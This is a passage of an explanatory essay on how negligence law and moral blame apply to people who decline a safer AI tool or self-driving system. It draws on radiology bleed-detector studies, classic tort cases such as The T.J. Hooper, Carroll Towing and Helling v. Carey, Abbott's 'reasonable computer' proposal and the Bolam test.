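# How a safer automated option changes the blame placed on people who decline it

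## What counts as declining a safer machine, and how fault is judged

A person declines a safer machine when they rely on their own judgement or skill even though an available automated system does the same task with less harm on average. Whether they are at fault if somebody then gets hurt is partly an ethical question about blame and partly a question for the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Software now reads medical scans, steers cars, checks company accounts and searches case law, in some settings more reliably than the people who do those jobs. An injury that a court would once have put down to bad luck, or to the ordinary limits of a competent person, can look avoidable if an available machine would probably have prevented it.

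Two cases recur below. The first is a lawsuit that researchers at Brown University, Penn State and Seton Hall invented for an experiment with mock jurors, people who judge the case as a juror would. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, and the abstract of the paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the facts of the case. A 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and has a head scan to check for bleeding in the brain. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist, knowing this, reads the scan and concludes that there is no bleed. The patient therefore receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and is dangerous for anyone who is bleeding. The patient does have a bleed, suffers irreversible brain damage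 and sues the radiologist.

The second case is a driver who owns a car that can drive itself on a given road, prefers to steer by hand, and hits a pedestrian the car would have braked for. Few people are in that position yet. Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but the person behind the wheel remains responsible for the vehicle at all times (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*). Tesla aims to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones where its robotaxis run (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). BMW developed a "Level 3" system, which drives under set conditions while the person stays ready to take back control, but is leaving it off the facelifted 7 Series because too few customers wanted it (Padeanu, 2026,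 *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*).

A customer who never bought the system has not declined it in the sense used here, because there was nothing in the car to switch on. The same goes for a radiologist whose hospital never bought a bleed detector. Both cases involve a choice about what to buy, and that choice may still deserve criticism.

### Non-use, override and takeover

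People decline an available machine in three ways. In non-use, they never switch it on or consult it, as when the radiologist leaves the bleed detector off or the driver never engages the self-driving mode. In an override, they receive the machine's advice and act against it, as the radiologist in the invented lawsuit did. In a takeover, they take control back from a system that is already doing the task, as when the driver lets the car drive for twenty minutes and then grabs the wheel.

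Overriding the machine leaves the most awkward evidence, because the radiologist had a correct warning about this particular patient and the patient's lawyer can show it to the court. But radiologists who work with these tools override them all the time because the tools raise false alarms, and anyone who looks only at the override that led to a lawsuit misses the ones that were right. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who used a bleed detector, only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and just two agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their own first impression.

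A radiologist who leaves the tool off ignores no warning, so they look less stubborn than one who overrides it. Nobody knows for certain what the tool would have found, either. But there is a case for judging non-use more severely than override, because a radiologist who overrides has at least weighed the machine's finding against the scan, while one who leaves the tool off never sees that finding.

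English lawyers have started to treat non-use as a possible wrong in its own right. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges. The statement also uses a radiologist as its example. According to a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is effective at finding tumours may face criticism, especially if that decision cannot withstand logical analysis. Another firm, Browne Jacobson, titled its commentary *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, but wrote only that failing to use AI may "in some cases" be legally dangerous.

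A driver who takes over from an automated system interrupts something that was working, whereas one who never engaged it has just carried on driving as people always have. If a crash follows within seconds of the takeover, the interruption looks like its cause. Yet many systems are designed to depend on the driver taking over. A person supervising a Tesla is supposed to step in when the software makes an error, and a Level 3 car may prompt its driver to take over. Taking the wheel can therefore be a mistake or exactly what the driver was there to do, depending on what the driver saw and how much time there was to think.

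### Cause, blame and liability

"The radiologist was responsible" can mean several things, and they come apart.

Responsibility can be causal, meaning that the misreading helped cause the harm. Causal responsibility does not by itself imply criticism. The doctor who gave the t-PA was also a cause, and so was the clinical emergency that made everyone hurry.

Saying that a radiologist is to blame can mean that she deserves reproach. Moral blame depends on her state of mind: whether she looked properly, whether she had a reason to distrust the machine's flag, and whether she dismissed it out of pride or after twenty false alarms in one shift. Two radiologists who write the same wrong report can therefore deserve very different amounts of blame.

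Blame can also mean legal liability, where a court would order somebody to pay. Liability tracks moral blame only loosely. A well-meaning person who does her best is still liable if her best falls below the required standard, and a reckless one who hurts nobody owes no compensation. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong. An AI system can be among the causes of an injury, but it cannot be liable because, as Clyde & Co note, it has no legal personality. If no person or organisation is liable, the injured patient bears the loss.

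### The elements of negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is a kind of damage the law compensates. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that American and German courts both analyse medical malpractice in roughly this way. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026), a trial attorney's article in Colorado Lawyer, argues that AI tools don't change this framework and that liability depends on how people used the tool.

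Duty is rarely in dispute in the two recurring cases, and the damage is clear. Radiologists owe a duty to the patients whose scans they read, and drivers owe one to other people on the road.

The argument is over breach. A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of care the law requires. Courts set that level by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would do. They compare a driver with an ordinarily careful driver and a radiologist with a reasonably careful radiologist. For radiologists, there is a long-running dispute over the custom rule, under which the profession's ordinary practice settles what a reasonably careful radiologist would do. Tacconelli and colleagues describe a gradual shift in both countries away from custom and towards what a competent physician would do in the circumstances, given the knowledge and resources available.

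A safer machine can affect a negligence claim by adding to the precautions a person could have taken. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) states the underlying principle that no theory of negligence holds people liable for harm they could not have prevented by taking greater care. Suppose that a bleed is so faint that most careful radiologists would miss it. Before a detector for such bleeds existed, the patient had no claim, because a careful radiologist could not reasonably have done more. Once a working detector is available, the radiologist can use it. The duty and the injury are the same, but breach is a judgement about which precautions a person should have taken, and using the detector is now one of the precautions to consider.

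That does not settle whether she was at fault, because many available precautions are not compulsory. Driving everywhere at walking pace would save many lives, but no court requires it. A bleed detector costs money, takes time to use, and raises false alarms that people then investigate, so someone still has to judge whether a reasonable radiologist would have used it, or believed its result.

Selbst observes that most writing on autonomous vehicles predicts that liability will move from drivers to manufacturers, because a car that drives itself has no human driver who could be negligent. A person who declines the system becomes that driver again, so choosing to steer can change who the likely defendant is, whether or not the choice was reasonable.

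The claimant must also prove causation by showing, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), what would have happened with proper care. This is hardest when the radiologist never ran the tool, because the claimant then has to reconstruct its output, which Clyde & Co expect to be difficult. If she ran the tool and overrode a flag, the flag is on record.

Researchers who put such cases to the public usually remove these complications on purpose. The 282 mock jurors in the head-scan study answered only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, yes or no. Tacconelli and colleagues used an invented case about a chemotherapy dose and told participants that causation was not in dispute. They then asked how far participants agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. Both experiments therefore measure opinions about breach. A clinician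 whom participants judged to be at fault might still win in court if the breach was not shown to have caused the harm.

### Who decides whether there was a breach

In the United States, lay jurors usually decide fault. Each side hires its own medical experts, who contradict one another, and the jury chooses the account of reasonable practice it finds more convincing. German judges take a more active part and routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion carries substantial and often decisive weight. The parties may bring their own experts, but Tacconelli and colleagues note that these experts' opinions typically carry less weight.

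According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Civil justice in England and Wales*, a judge sitting alone decides most civil cases that reach trial there, finding the facts, applying the law and giving written or spoken reasons. The right to ask for a jury covers only a few kinds of claim, such as fraud and false imprisonment, and does not extend to negligence. Parliament removed the presumption in favour of juries in libel and slander in 2013, according to the *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013).

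English judges still depend on experts to say what a reasonable radiologist does, but they need not accept what the experts say. In *KJY v University College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust*, a 2023 judgment about a hip abnormality on a child's X-rays, the judge, Dias, spent 65 paragraphs on the expert evidence. One expert had suggested that a radiologist looking for a different problem did not need to review the whole image. CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging* recounts that the judge held this was wrong and pointed to evidence from one of the reporting radiologists that incidental findings are part of the daily job. The case did not involve AI, but a judge could test an expert's reasons in the same way if the expert testified that reasonable radiologists ignore the detector.

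Who judges fault probably affects the results. Tacconelli and colleagues gave their chemotherapy case to 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. Across all versions of the case, the physicians rated the doctor's decision as more reasonable than the American laypeople did, by about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. German laypeople were slightly harsher than the Americans, so general German leniency does not explain the gap. The physicians came from four academic hospitals and may have had little experience of testifying, so they are an imperfect substitute for real court experts.

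The debate relies heavily on experiments like this because there is little other evidence. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are not yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study, and most malpractice claims settle out of the public record or take years to reach judgment.

### "Safer" is a claim about averages

A machine is safer if, over many cases, it makes fewer harmful errors than the people it would assist or replace. For cars, that might mean fewer injuries per million miles. For head scans, recent figures come from *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, in which Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial bleed detectors on 3,902 past scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. The radiologist on call, typically a trainee, had originally read each scan, and a fully qualified radiologist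 had read it again within a few days.

| Reader | Bleeds found, of 176 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| On-call radiologist | 152 (86.4%) | 21 |
| Second radiologist | 168 (95.5%) | 17 |
| Best AI tool | 159 (90.3%) | 39 |
| Second AI tool | 112 (63.6%) | 94 |
| Third AI tool | 108 (61.4%) | 105 |

The best tool found more bleeds than the on-call radiologist, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It found fewer than the second radiologist. The other two tools did worse than both radiologists. All these percentages may be slightly too high, because the researchers did not re-examine scans that both radiologists and all three tools had marked as clear, so any bleed they all missed was not counted.

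These numbers also bear on causation. The on-call radiologists missed 24 bleeds. The best tool flagged 17 of those, and the other two flagged 3 each. If a radiologist had left the best tool off and missed a bleed, a patient could argue from these figures alone that the tool would more likely than not have caught it. The same argument fails for either of the other tools. The on-call radiologists also found 10 of the 17 bleeds that the best tool missed. How far an average like this applies to a particular scan is a separate question.

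### Three views of the person who declines

One view is that a person who declines a machine known to be safer is careless, like anyone who skips an available precaution. A second is that professionals meet the standard of care if competent colleagues would respect their reasons for declining, even when the machine turns out to have been right. A third is that the hospital or company that chose the tool, trained the staff and set the workload should answer for the harm, and the person who declined the tool mostly should not.

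The disagreement is partly about principle, such as whether a profession may set its own standard, and whether blame belongs with whoever made the last decision or whoever arranged the conditions for it. Much of the rest is about facts, such as whether a machine that is safer on average is also safer in the case at hand, whether jurors punish people more for overriding a machine than for not using one, and whether drivers are treated the same as doctors. Another factual question is whether people who fear blame for declining begin to follow the machine when their own evidence gives them good reason not to.

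## The view that declining a safer machine is careless

The case for blame starts with the harm to the victim. If a radiologist misses a brain bleed, the patient suffers the same damage whether the cause was laziness, pride or ordinary human error. On this view, anyone who skips an easy precaution against serious harm, such as a smoke alarm or a bleed detector, owes the victim a good reason. The argument does not assume that machines are wise or that doctors are incompetent.

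A person who declines a safer machine might say that nobody else in the trade uses it either, or that they honestly did their best without it. Courts were rejecting both excuses long before software existed.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. According to the 1932 appeal judgment, in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, the tugs passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off the New Jersey coast with its cargo.

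The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten every morning and evening. The master of another northbound tow heard the substance of the morning forecast, saw his barometer falling, and put in at the Breakwater. Three more tows followed him. The evening forecast was worse. The Hooper and the Montrose received neither forecast because the only radios on board, the masters' own sets, which the court called "partly a toy", weren't working.

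Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the court had to decide whether it was a defense that the trade had not yet generally adopted them. Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held that it was not. What a trade usually does is good evidence of reasonable care but does not define it, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. A radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave crews warnings they could get in no other way. The court held the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked radios, and liable for their part in the losses.

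A bleed detector is a similar case. Suppose a hospital has one that is cheap to run, and some radiologists rely on it while others leave it off. If the detector is as good as the radio was, a radiologist who leaves it off can't defend herself just by pointing to colleagues who do the same.

But the decision is narrower than its famous lines suggest. Hand added that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so the court did not have to overrule a settled practice. The evidence on causation was also unusually good. The master of the Montrose testified that he would have sheltered if he had heard such a forecast, and four other masters had sheltered after hearing a milder one. The company that had sent the tugs out without proper sets had to pay, and neither master was on trial for trusting his own judgment of the weather.

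### Burden, probability and loss

Hand later put the reasoning into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about the Anna C, a barge loaded with flour and moored in New York harbour in January 1944. Men from a tug adjusted the barge's lines carelessly. It broke loose with five other barges and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man employed to look after it, had been gone for 21 hours, and nobody else was aboard to notice the leak. The barge tipped over, dumped the flour and sank.

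The barge's owner wanted compensation from the companies behind the tug and its crew. They answered that the owner was partly to blame because its man should have been on board. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

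B < P × L

A precaution is required when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The court held that the owner should have had a man aboard during daylight working hours, at least in a harbour as busy as that one was in wartime. It left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Hand put no numbers into his formula, so this example uses invented ones. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, and for those the relevant P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose radiologists at one hospital miss 30 bleeds in 1,000 head scans, but would miss 15 with a detection tool. The tool costs $20 a scan and raises 50 false alarms, each of which costs $2,000 to investigate. Each missed bleed does $200,000 of harm to the patient.

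| Item | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tool | 1,000 × $20 | $20,000 |
| Investigating false alarms | 50 × $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Total burden | | $120,000 |
| Harm avoided | (30 − 15) × $200,000 | $3,000,000 |

Using the tool on a single scan lowers the chance of a miss from 3% to 1.5%. That reduction is worth $3,000, which is 25 times the $120 burden, so leaving the tool off fails Hand's test.

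Changing one number does not easily change the result either. If the tool prevented only one miss in every 1,000 scans, instead of 15, it would avoid $200,000 of harm and still be worth using. The same is true if it still prevented 15 misses but raised a false alarm on all the other scans, because investigating them would cost less than $2 million. When the injury is brain damage and the precaution costs $20, only a very bad tool would not be worth using, and this is the view's main strength. A radiologist who leaves the tool off can't defend that choice by saying the tool is often wrong, because a tool can often be wrong and still prevent far more harm than it costs.

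### A cheap eye test

The tug case left open what a court should do when a whole profession's settled practice looks too lax. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington ruled against ophthalmologists who had followed their profession's standard practice.

Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists since 1959, mostly for trouble with her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them tested the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. The doctor thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

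Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40. The reason was that glaucoma affected perhaps one in 25,000 people below that age, compared with two or three in a hundred above it. The jury found for the doctors and the first appeal court agreed, but the state supreme court reversed. Quoting the tug case, it held that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law for not giving it in time. It sent the case back for a jury to decide only the damages.

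Hand's formula could support that result. If losing one's sight costs $1 million (an invented figure), a one-in-25,000 chance of losing it justifies spending up to $40 per patient on testing, including any follow-up. But the court did not make this calculation. It reasoned that the one young patient with the disease was "entitled to the same protection" as patients over 40. That argument would apply however rare the disease was.

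Three of the judges agreed with the result but were uneasy about calling the doctors negligent. Justice Utter wrote for them that the court seemed to be putting "a stigma of moral blame" on doctors who had taken all the precautions their profession commonly prescribed. He thought the court was choosing who should bear the loss, an innocent patient or a doctor who could have prevented it with a simple test. That comes close to strict liability, which makes people pay for harm whether or not they were careless. If he is right, the case may not show that declining a safer machine is careless, only that the person who declined it should pay for the harm.

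In *Physicians and Surgeons*, published in the Washington Law Review, Peizer (1975) attacked the decision on its facts. The pressure test could scratch the cornea. High pressure did not always mean glaucoma, and normal pressure did not rule it out. Doctors also had many other tests that were about as simple, cheap and safe, such as blood counts, urine tests and electrocardiograms. If a one-in-25,000 chance of glaucoma was enough to make the pressure test compulsory, it was hard to see why a doctor could safely omit any of the others.

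Washington's legislature reacted within about a year. Under a 1975 statute, a patient has to prove that the doctor failed to exercise the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". According to a legislative report quoted by Peizer, the bill arose from the Helling decision, and its original draft was a return to the earlier standard.

The legislature's attempt to overturn Helling did not quite work. One difficulty was the wording, since a profession can possess a skill it doesn't routinely use, and every ophthalmologist in the state knew how to test eye pressure. According to a commentary by Casemine, a legal database, the state's courts held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that the legislation had not entirely overturned Helling. In *Harris v. Groth* (1983), available on vLex, the state supreme court held that the standard the legislature had enacted was itself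 "one of reasonable prudence". The usual jury instruction is similar, according to a Washington State Legislature (2005) bill report. It requires a doctor to show the skill, care and learning expected of a "reasonably prudent doctor" in the same circumstances. The principle therefore survived in Washington, although Peizer describes Helling as a break with the custom rule that had traditionally governed medical malpractice.

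The more closely an unused AI tool resembles the eye test, the more Helling helps a patient who sues over it. The majority stressed that the test involved no judgement and left no doubt about the result, and Utter required results that were "definitive". Bleed detectors don't give definitive results, so a radiologist has to decide what each flag means. In the Stockholm comparison by Järlevi and colleagues, about one in five of the best tool's flags was false, as were nearly half of the worst tool's. But if Peizer is right, the doctors in Helling lost even though the eye test was less definitive than the court supposed.

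### Abbott's "reasonable computer"

In all of these cases the court compared the defendant with a careful person who used the precaution. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, proposes changing the law so that courts compare the defendant with the machine instead. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he argues that once computers are safer than people at a task, and it is practical to hand the task over, courts should ask what the computer would have done.

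The view that declining a safer machine is careless rests on the rule that everyone must meet the standard of ordinary prudence, even people who can't. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to lower that standard for a defendant who was less intelligent than most people. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later explained that a man born "hasty and awkward" does his neighbours as much damage as a man who is careless on purpose. A driver with slow reflexes or poor eyesight is therefore already liable for crashes that an ordinary driver would have avoided, even if the slower driver did their best. Abbott argues that when computers drive better than everyone, all human drivers will be in that position, and that if it is fair to hold slow drivers to the ordinary standard, it will be fair to hold everyone to the computer's.

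In Abbott's example, a driver is going forty miles an hour on a dry road when a child runs out 150 feet ahead. The driver can't stop in time and hits the child. Today the driver might well not be liable if no ordinary person could have stopped either. Under Abbott's standard, the child's lawyer would show that the same model of car, driven by software, stops in about 100 feet. The driver would lose, even though the software has faster reactions and better sensors than any human.

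Abbott lists four exceptions to the standard: no computer could do the task at the time, the defendant had no access to one, it was prohibitively expensive, or there was some overriding reason not to use it, such as a regulation requiring a human operator. Ordinary drivers would not be liable for failing to buy a perfectly safe car that cost a million dollars. The driver whose car already has a self-driving mode would find it much harder to claim an exception. The radiologist might have one, because a tool that only advises can't take over her job. The last exception would also protect her where the rules require a doctor to read the scan.

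In a milder version of this view, courts keep the reasonable person standard but hold that a reasonable person would have let the car drive. Abbott rejects this with an example. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a human in general but only half as safe on icy roads. A woman driving herself hits a patch of black ice and crashes, though she drove as well as anyone could. If the court asks whether she should have been driving at all, she loses because the car is safer in general, even though it would probably have crashed too. If the court asks whether she should have been driving on ice, it has to work out what the car would have done there, which is Abbott's own test, and also decide whether she could have known that in advance. He concludes that courts should compare what the driver did with what the computer would have done, and not judge the earlier choice to drive.

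That deals with the ice, but it is unfair to a driver who is safer than the software overall. She will still have an occasional crash that the software would have avoided, and under Abbott's test she pays for each one. She gets nothing for avoiding crashes that the software would have had. She could do less harm than the machine over a lifetime and still be better off financially if she let it drive. Abbott acknowledges that professional or above-average drivers may be safer than a self-driving car, and says that the best results may need a mix of human and computer activity, but his test would discourage some of that human activity.

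Fault also depends on which computer sets the standard. The on-call radiologists in Stockholm would be at fault for 17 of their missed bleeds if the best of the three Stockholm tools set it, but for three if either of the other tools did. Abbott says courts could look to the customary, the average or the safest technology, and does not settle on one.

Abbott acknowledges that his standard would make people "essentially strictly liable" for accidents. People could still drive, but they would have to pay for the accidents they caused, and insurance for hand-driven cars would probably become very expensive. In *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) repeats the underlying aim of having tort law encourage automation where it prevents accidents. A driver who pays under this scheme has not necessarily done anything blameworthy. Like Utter's opinion in the glaucoma case, Abbott's argument is a good reason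 to shift the cost of an injury but a weaker reason to call the person who pays careless.

### What lawyers now say about AI and due care

Practising lawyers have mostly kept the reasonable person standard and asked whether a reasonable person would now use AI. In Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* (2025), the attorney Annmarie Giblin imagines a clinic that misses her breast cancer because it "just chose not to" use an AI tool that would have caught it. She says that choice in itself "could be seen to be the malpractice", though she doesn't think "we're there yet". Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects AI use to become a professional standard of care, but only after there is common evidence that AI is better and professional guidelines reflect it.

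By the summer of 2026 the language was a little firmer. In *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape*, Frank and Costa (2026) draw on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement for the principle that a professional can fall below the standard of care by failing to use AI. The word "can" still leaves open when that would happen. These are predictions and non-binding statements, and none is a judgment against someone who chose not to use an AI tool.

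The tug case suggests that courts can find liability before professional guidelines exist, although several of the people Bloomberg interviewed assume the guidelines will come first. Guidelines may not settle much once they do exist. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed a fairly small set of reported American cases, on technologies from railways to digital platforms. It found that defendants almost never won outright by complying with a technical or professional standard, and rarely lost just because they had broken one. Courts treated standards as evidence and then asked whether they fitted the risk in question and what people knew at the time. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to do the same with AI. A radiologist who ignored a guideline recommending a bleed detector would then have to justify her decision, but she would not automatically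 have been negligent, nor would the lack of a guideline automatically protect her.

### Where the argument is weakest

Hand's formula depends on accurate figures, and people are least likely to have the most important one, which is how much harm the safer machine would prevent in use. The invented hospital knew that its radiologists would miss 15 fewer bleeds with the tool. Accuracy tests don't provide that figure, because they measure what the tool finds when it works alone, and the benefit depends on what radiologists do with the results.

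The case for the worst tool in the Stockholm comparison depends on how radiologists respond to it. At the invented prices, catching the three extra bleeds it flagged would avoid $600,000 of harm, while running it on all 3,902 scans and investigating its 105 false alarms would cost about $288,000. So even this tool passes, provided the radiologists act on every correct flag and otherwise read as well as before. But they also found 47 bleeds that the tool missed, and the accuracy figures don't rule out that trusting a clear result from the tool would lead them to overlook some of these. If they overlooked just two, the net gain would be one bleed, worth $200,000, and the tool would fail.

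The formula also counts only the costs that someone includes. The example priced a false alarm at $2,000, as though it led only to extra checking. But in a case like the head-scan lawsuit, a false alarm could lead doctors to withhold the clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient who needs it. If that happened after 15 of the 50 false alarms, and did as much harm each time as a missed bleed, the tool would do slightly more harm than it prevented. A careful user would include this harm, but a lawyer who can point to a $20 price and one injured client has good reason to leave it out.

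Other drawbacks of using the safer option can't be given a monetary value. Abbott accepts that driving oneself may have value for freedom and autonomy, and would let people drive but make them pay for the resulting harm. Peizer's list of inexpensive tests raises a further problem: each precaution can seem worthwhile on its own, but a doctor who took all of them would have no time to see patients. Neither point does much to excuse a radiologist who left a single good tool switched off for no particular reason.

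A radiologist who overrode one flag is harder to judge than one who never runs the tool. Never running it is a policy, and a policy should be judged by its average results. If the tool prevents far more harm than it causes over 1,000 scans, a radiologist who never runs it made a bad choice before she saw any of the patients. An override is harder to judge by averages because it is a decision about one scan, made by someone who has looked at it.

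In the invented example, the tool's 15 useful flags fall on scans that the radiologist would have called clear. Suppose that its 50 false alarms do too. She then disagrees with the tool 65 times and is right 50 times, or about 77% of the time. Each disputed flag still has about a 23% chance of being correct. At $200,000 a miss, dismissing one carries an expected harm of about $46,000, while investigating it costs $2,000. A radiologist who dismisses all 65 without checking is therefore careless by Hand's test, even though she is usually right. The calculation justifies a second look at each disputed scan, but not accepting the tool's report without one.

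For a single flag, the radiologist may be able to see that the tool has reacted to a streak on the image where the patient moved. The 23% average then no longer applies, because she knows something about this scan that the average leaves out. On these figures, she can reasonably skip the check if the chance of a bleed is below 1%. Whether it was depends on what she saw and how well she understood it, and no log records that. A judge or jury has to estimate that chance months or years later, knowing that there was a bleed.

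Hand judged seamanship more leniently than equipment. When the gale broke, the masters of the two tugs could have tried to turn back for shelter, but they kept going. The court would not second-guess them because turning back might have been worse. In Go Syfert's text of the judgment, their decision "is final unless they made a plain error". The court also thought that a master who had heard the evening forecast and sailed past the Breakwater anyway would have been taking undue chances. The radiologist in the head-scan lawsuit had the warning, like the master who had heard the forecast, and also made a skilled judgement about the scan, like the masters in the gale.

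## The view that reasonable professional judgement protects a refusal

Hand would not second-guess two tug masters who kept going in a gale. Courts have traditionally given doctors much more protection by letting the medical profession decide what counts as careful treatment. The second view holds that this protection also covers a refusal to use AI. On this view, a radiologist who leaves the bleed detector off, or disbelieves its flag, is not negligent if competent radiologists would accept her decision, even if the machine was right.

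How far that protects her depends on which colleagues count. American courts have traditionally looked to what doctors ordinarily do, and English courts to what a responsible group of doctors would defend. While a profession is still adopting a new tool, a refusal can pass one test and fail the other.

### The custom rule in American malpractice law

A towing company can follow its trade's usual practice and still be found negligent, because that practice is only evidence of reasonable care. In malpractice cases, American courts traditionally treated the profession's usual practice as the standard itself. The patient needed an expert to testify that the doctor had departed from it, and a doctor who had followed it won, which is why Helling was such a shock. Many states also protected doctors who followed a respectable minority of the profession.

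There are decent reasons for the rule. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that custom rules make facts easier to find, shield defendants from a judge's biases and make results more predictable. For example, a radiologist can find out today what her colleagues do with a bleed detector, but not what a jury will think of its error rate in four years.

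The drawback, Berz writes, is that a doctor who innovates risks liability whenever a patient comes to harm, even if the innovation is better on average, while a doctor who sticks to the customary method can defeat every claim. Applied to AI, the rule protects a radiologist who leaves the detector off, but only until most other radiologists use it. Either way, the court does not have to decide whether the detector is any good.

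American courts have been moving away from the rule for decades. In *The Quiet Demise of Deference to Custom* (2000), the law professor Philip Peters counted a dozen states whose courts had expressly refused to defer to medical custom. Courts in nine more had described the standard as that of a reasonable physician, without directly addressing custom. Under that standard, ordinary practice is still strong evidence, but a jury may find it inadequate.

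The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics, publishes "restatements" that summarise the common law for courts. Its restatement on medical malpractice, approved in 2024, defines reasonable care as what similar providers would regard as competent in the same or similar circumstances. Doctors' opinions therefore still set the standard, but doctors can regard a common practice as incompetent. Radiologists in an overworked department, for example, might routinely skip the second look at a flagged scan and still admit that they shouldn't. Courts don't have to follow a restatement, although many do, and where a state's legislature has set its own malpractice standard, courts must apply that instead.

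Under the old rule, the radiologist's expert only had to report that most departments don't run a detector. Under the newer test, the expert has to say whether competent radiologists who knew what this detector does would think it acceptable to leave it off. Leaving off a poor detector might be acceptable even in a state where most hospitals have bought one, while leaving off a good one might be unacceptable even where hardly any have.

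### Standard care as a safe harbour

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied the traditional approach to doctors who receive advice from an AI system. They considered eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends the standard treatment, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

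| AI recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Injury | Probable liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows | No | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Follows | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | Yes |
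| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |

The doctor is probably liable in only two of the table's eight cases. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* explains that a doctor faces liability only for departing from standard care, and only if an injury results. So if the AI correctly recommends an unusual treatment and the doctor gives the standard one instead, she is not liable, even though the patient is harmed. If the AI correctly recommends the standard treatment and the doctor rejects it, she is liable, but she would be just as liable if the advice had come from a textbook or if nobody had advised her.

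Price and colleagues concluded that the "safest" way for a doctor to use AI was "as a confirmatory tool", to support decisions she would have made anyway. They did not think this was a good result. According to MedTech Dive's summary of their argument, doctors who use AI only for confirmation may miss its benefits in the cases where it outperforms them.

They also predicted, in a passage that HealthExec quotes, that relying on AI to depart from standard care would "likely be a defense to liability well before" doctors became liable for rejecting its recommendations. If they are right, there will be some years in which a doctor can either follow or reject AI advice to depart from standard care and be legally safe. Eventually AI may become part of standard care itself, which would change the outcomes in the table even though the rule stayed the same.

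The table fits advice about treatment better than it fits the head-scan lawsuit. A drug dose can be standard or nonstandard whatever the AI recommends. But a flag on a scan is a claim about what is in the patient's head, and standard care for a radiologist means reading the scan competently. A radiologist who misses a bleed that a careful colleague would have seen unaided is in breach with or without the flag. If the bleed was so faint that careful radiologists often miss it, whether she is in breach depends on whether standard care now includes a second look at a flagged scan. The table can't be used to decide that, because it assumes we already know what standard care is.

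### Bolam and Bolitho

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient had electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or anyone holding him down, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether those precautions were wise. The hospital won, and the case established the English test for professional negligence, under which a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

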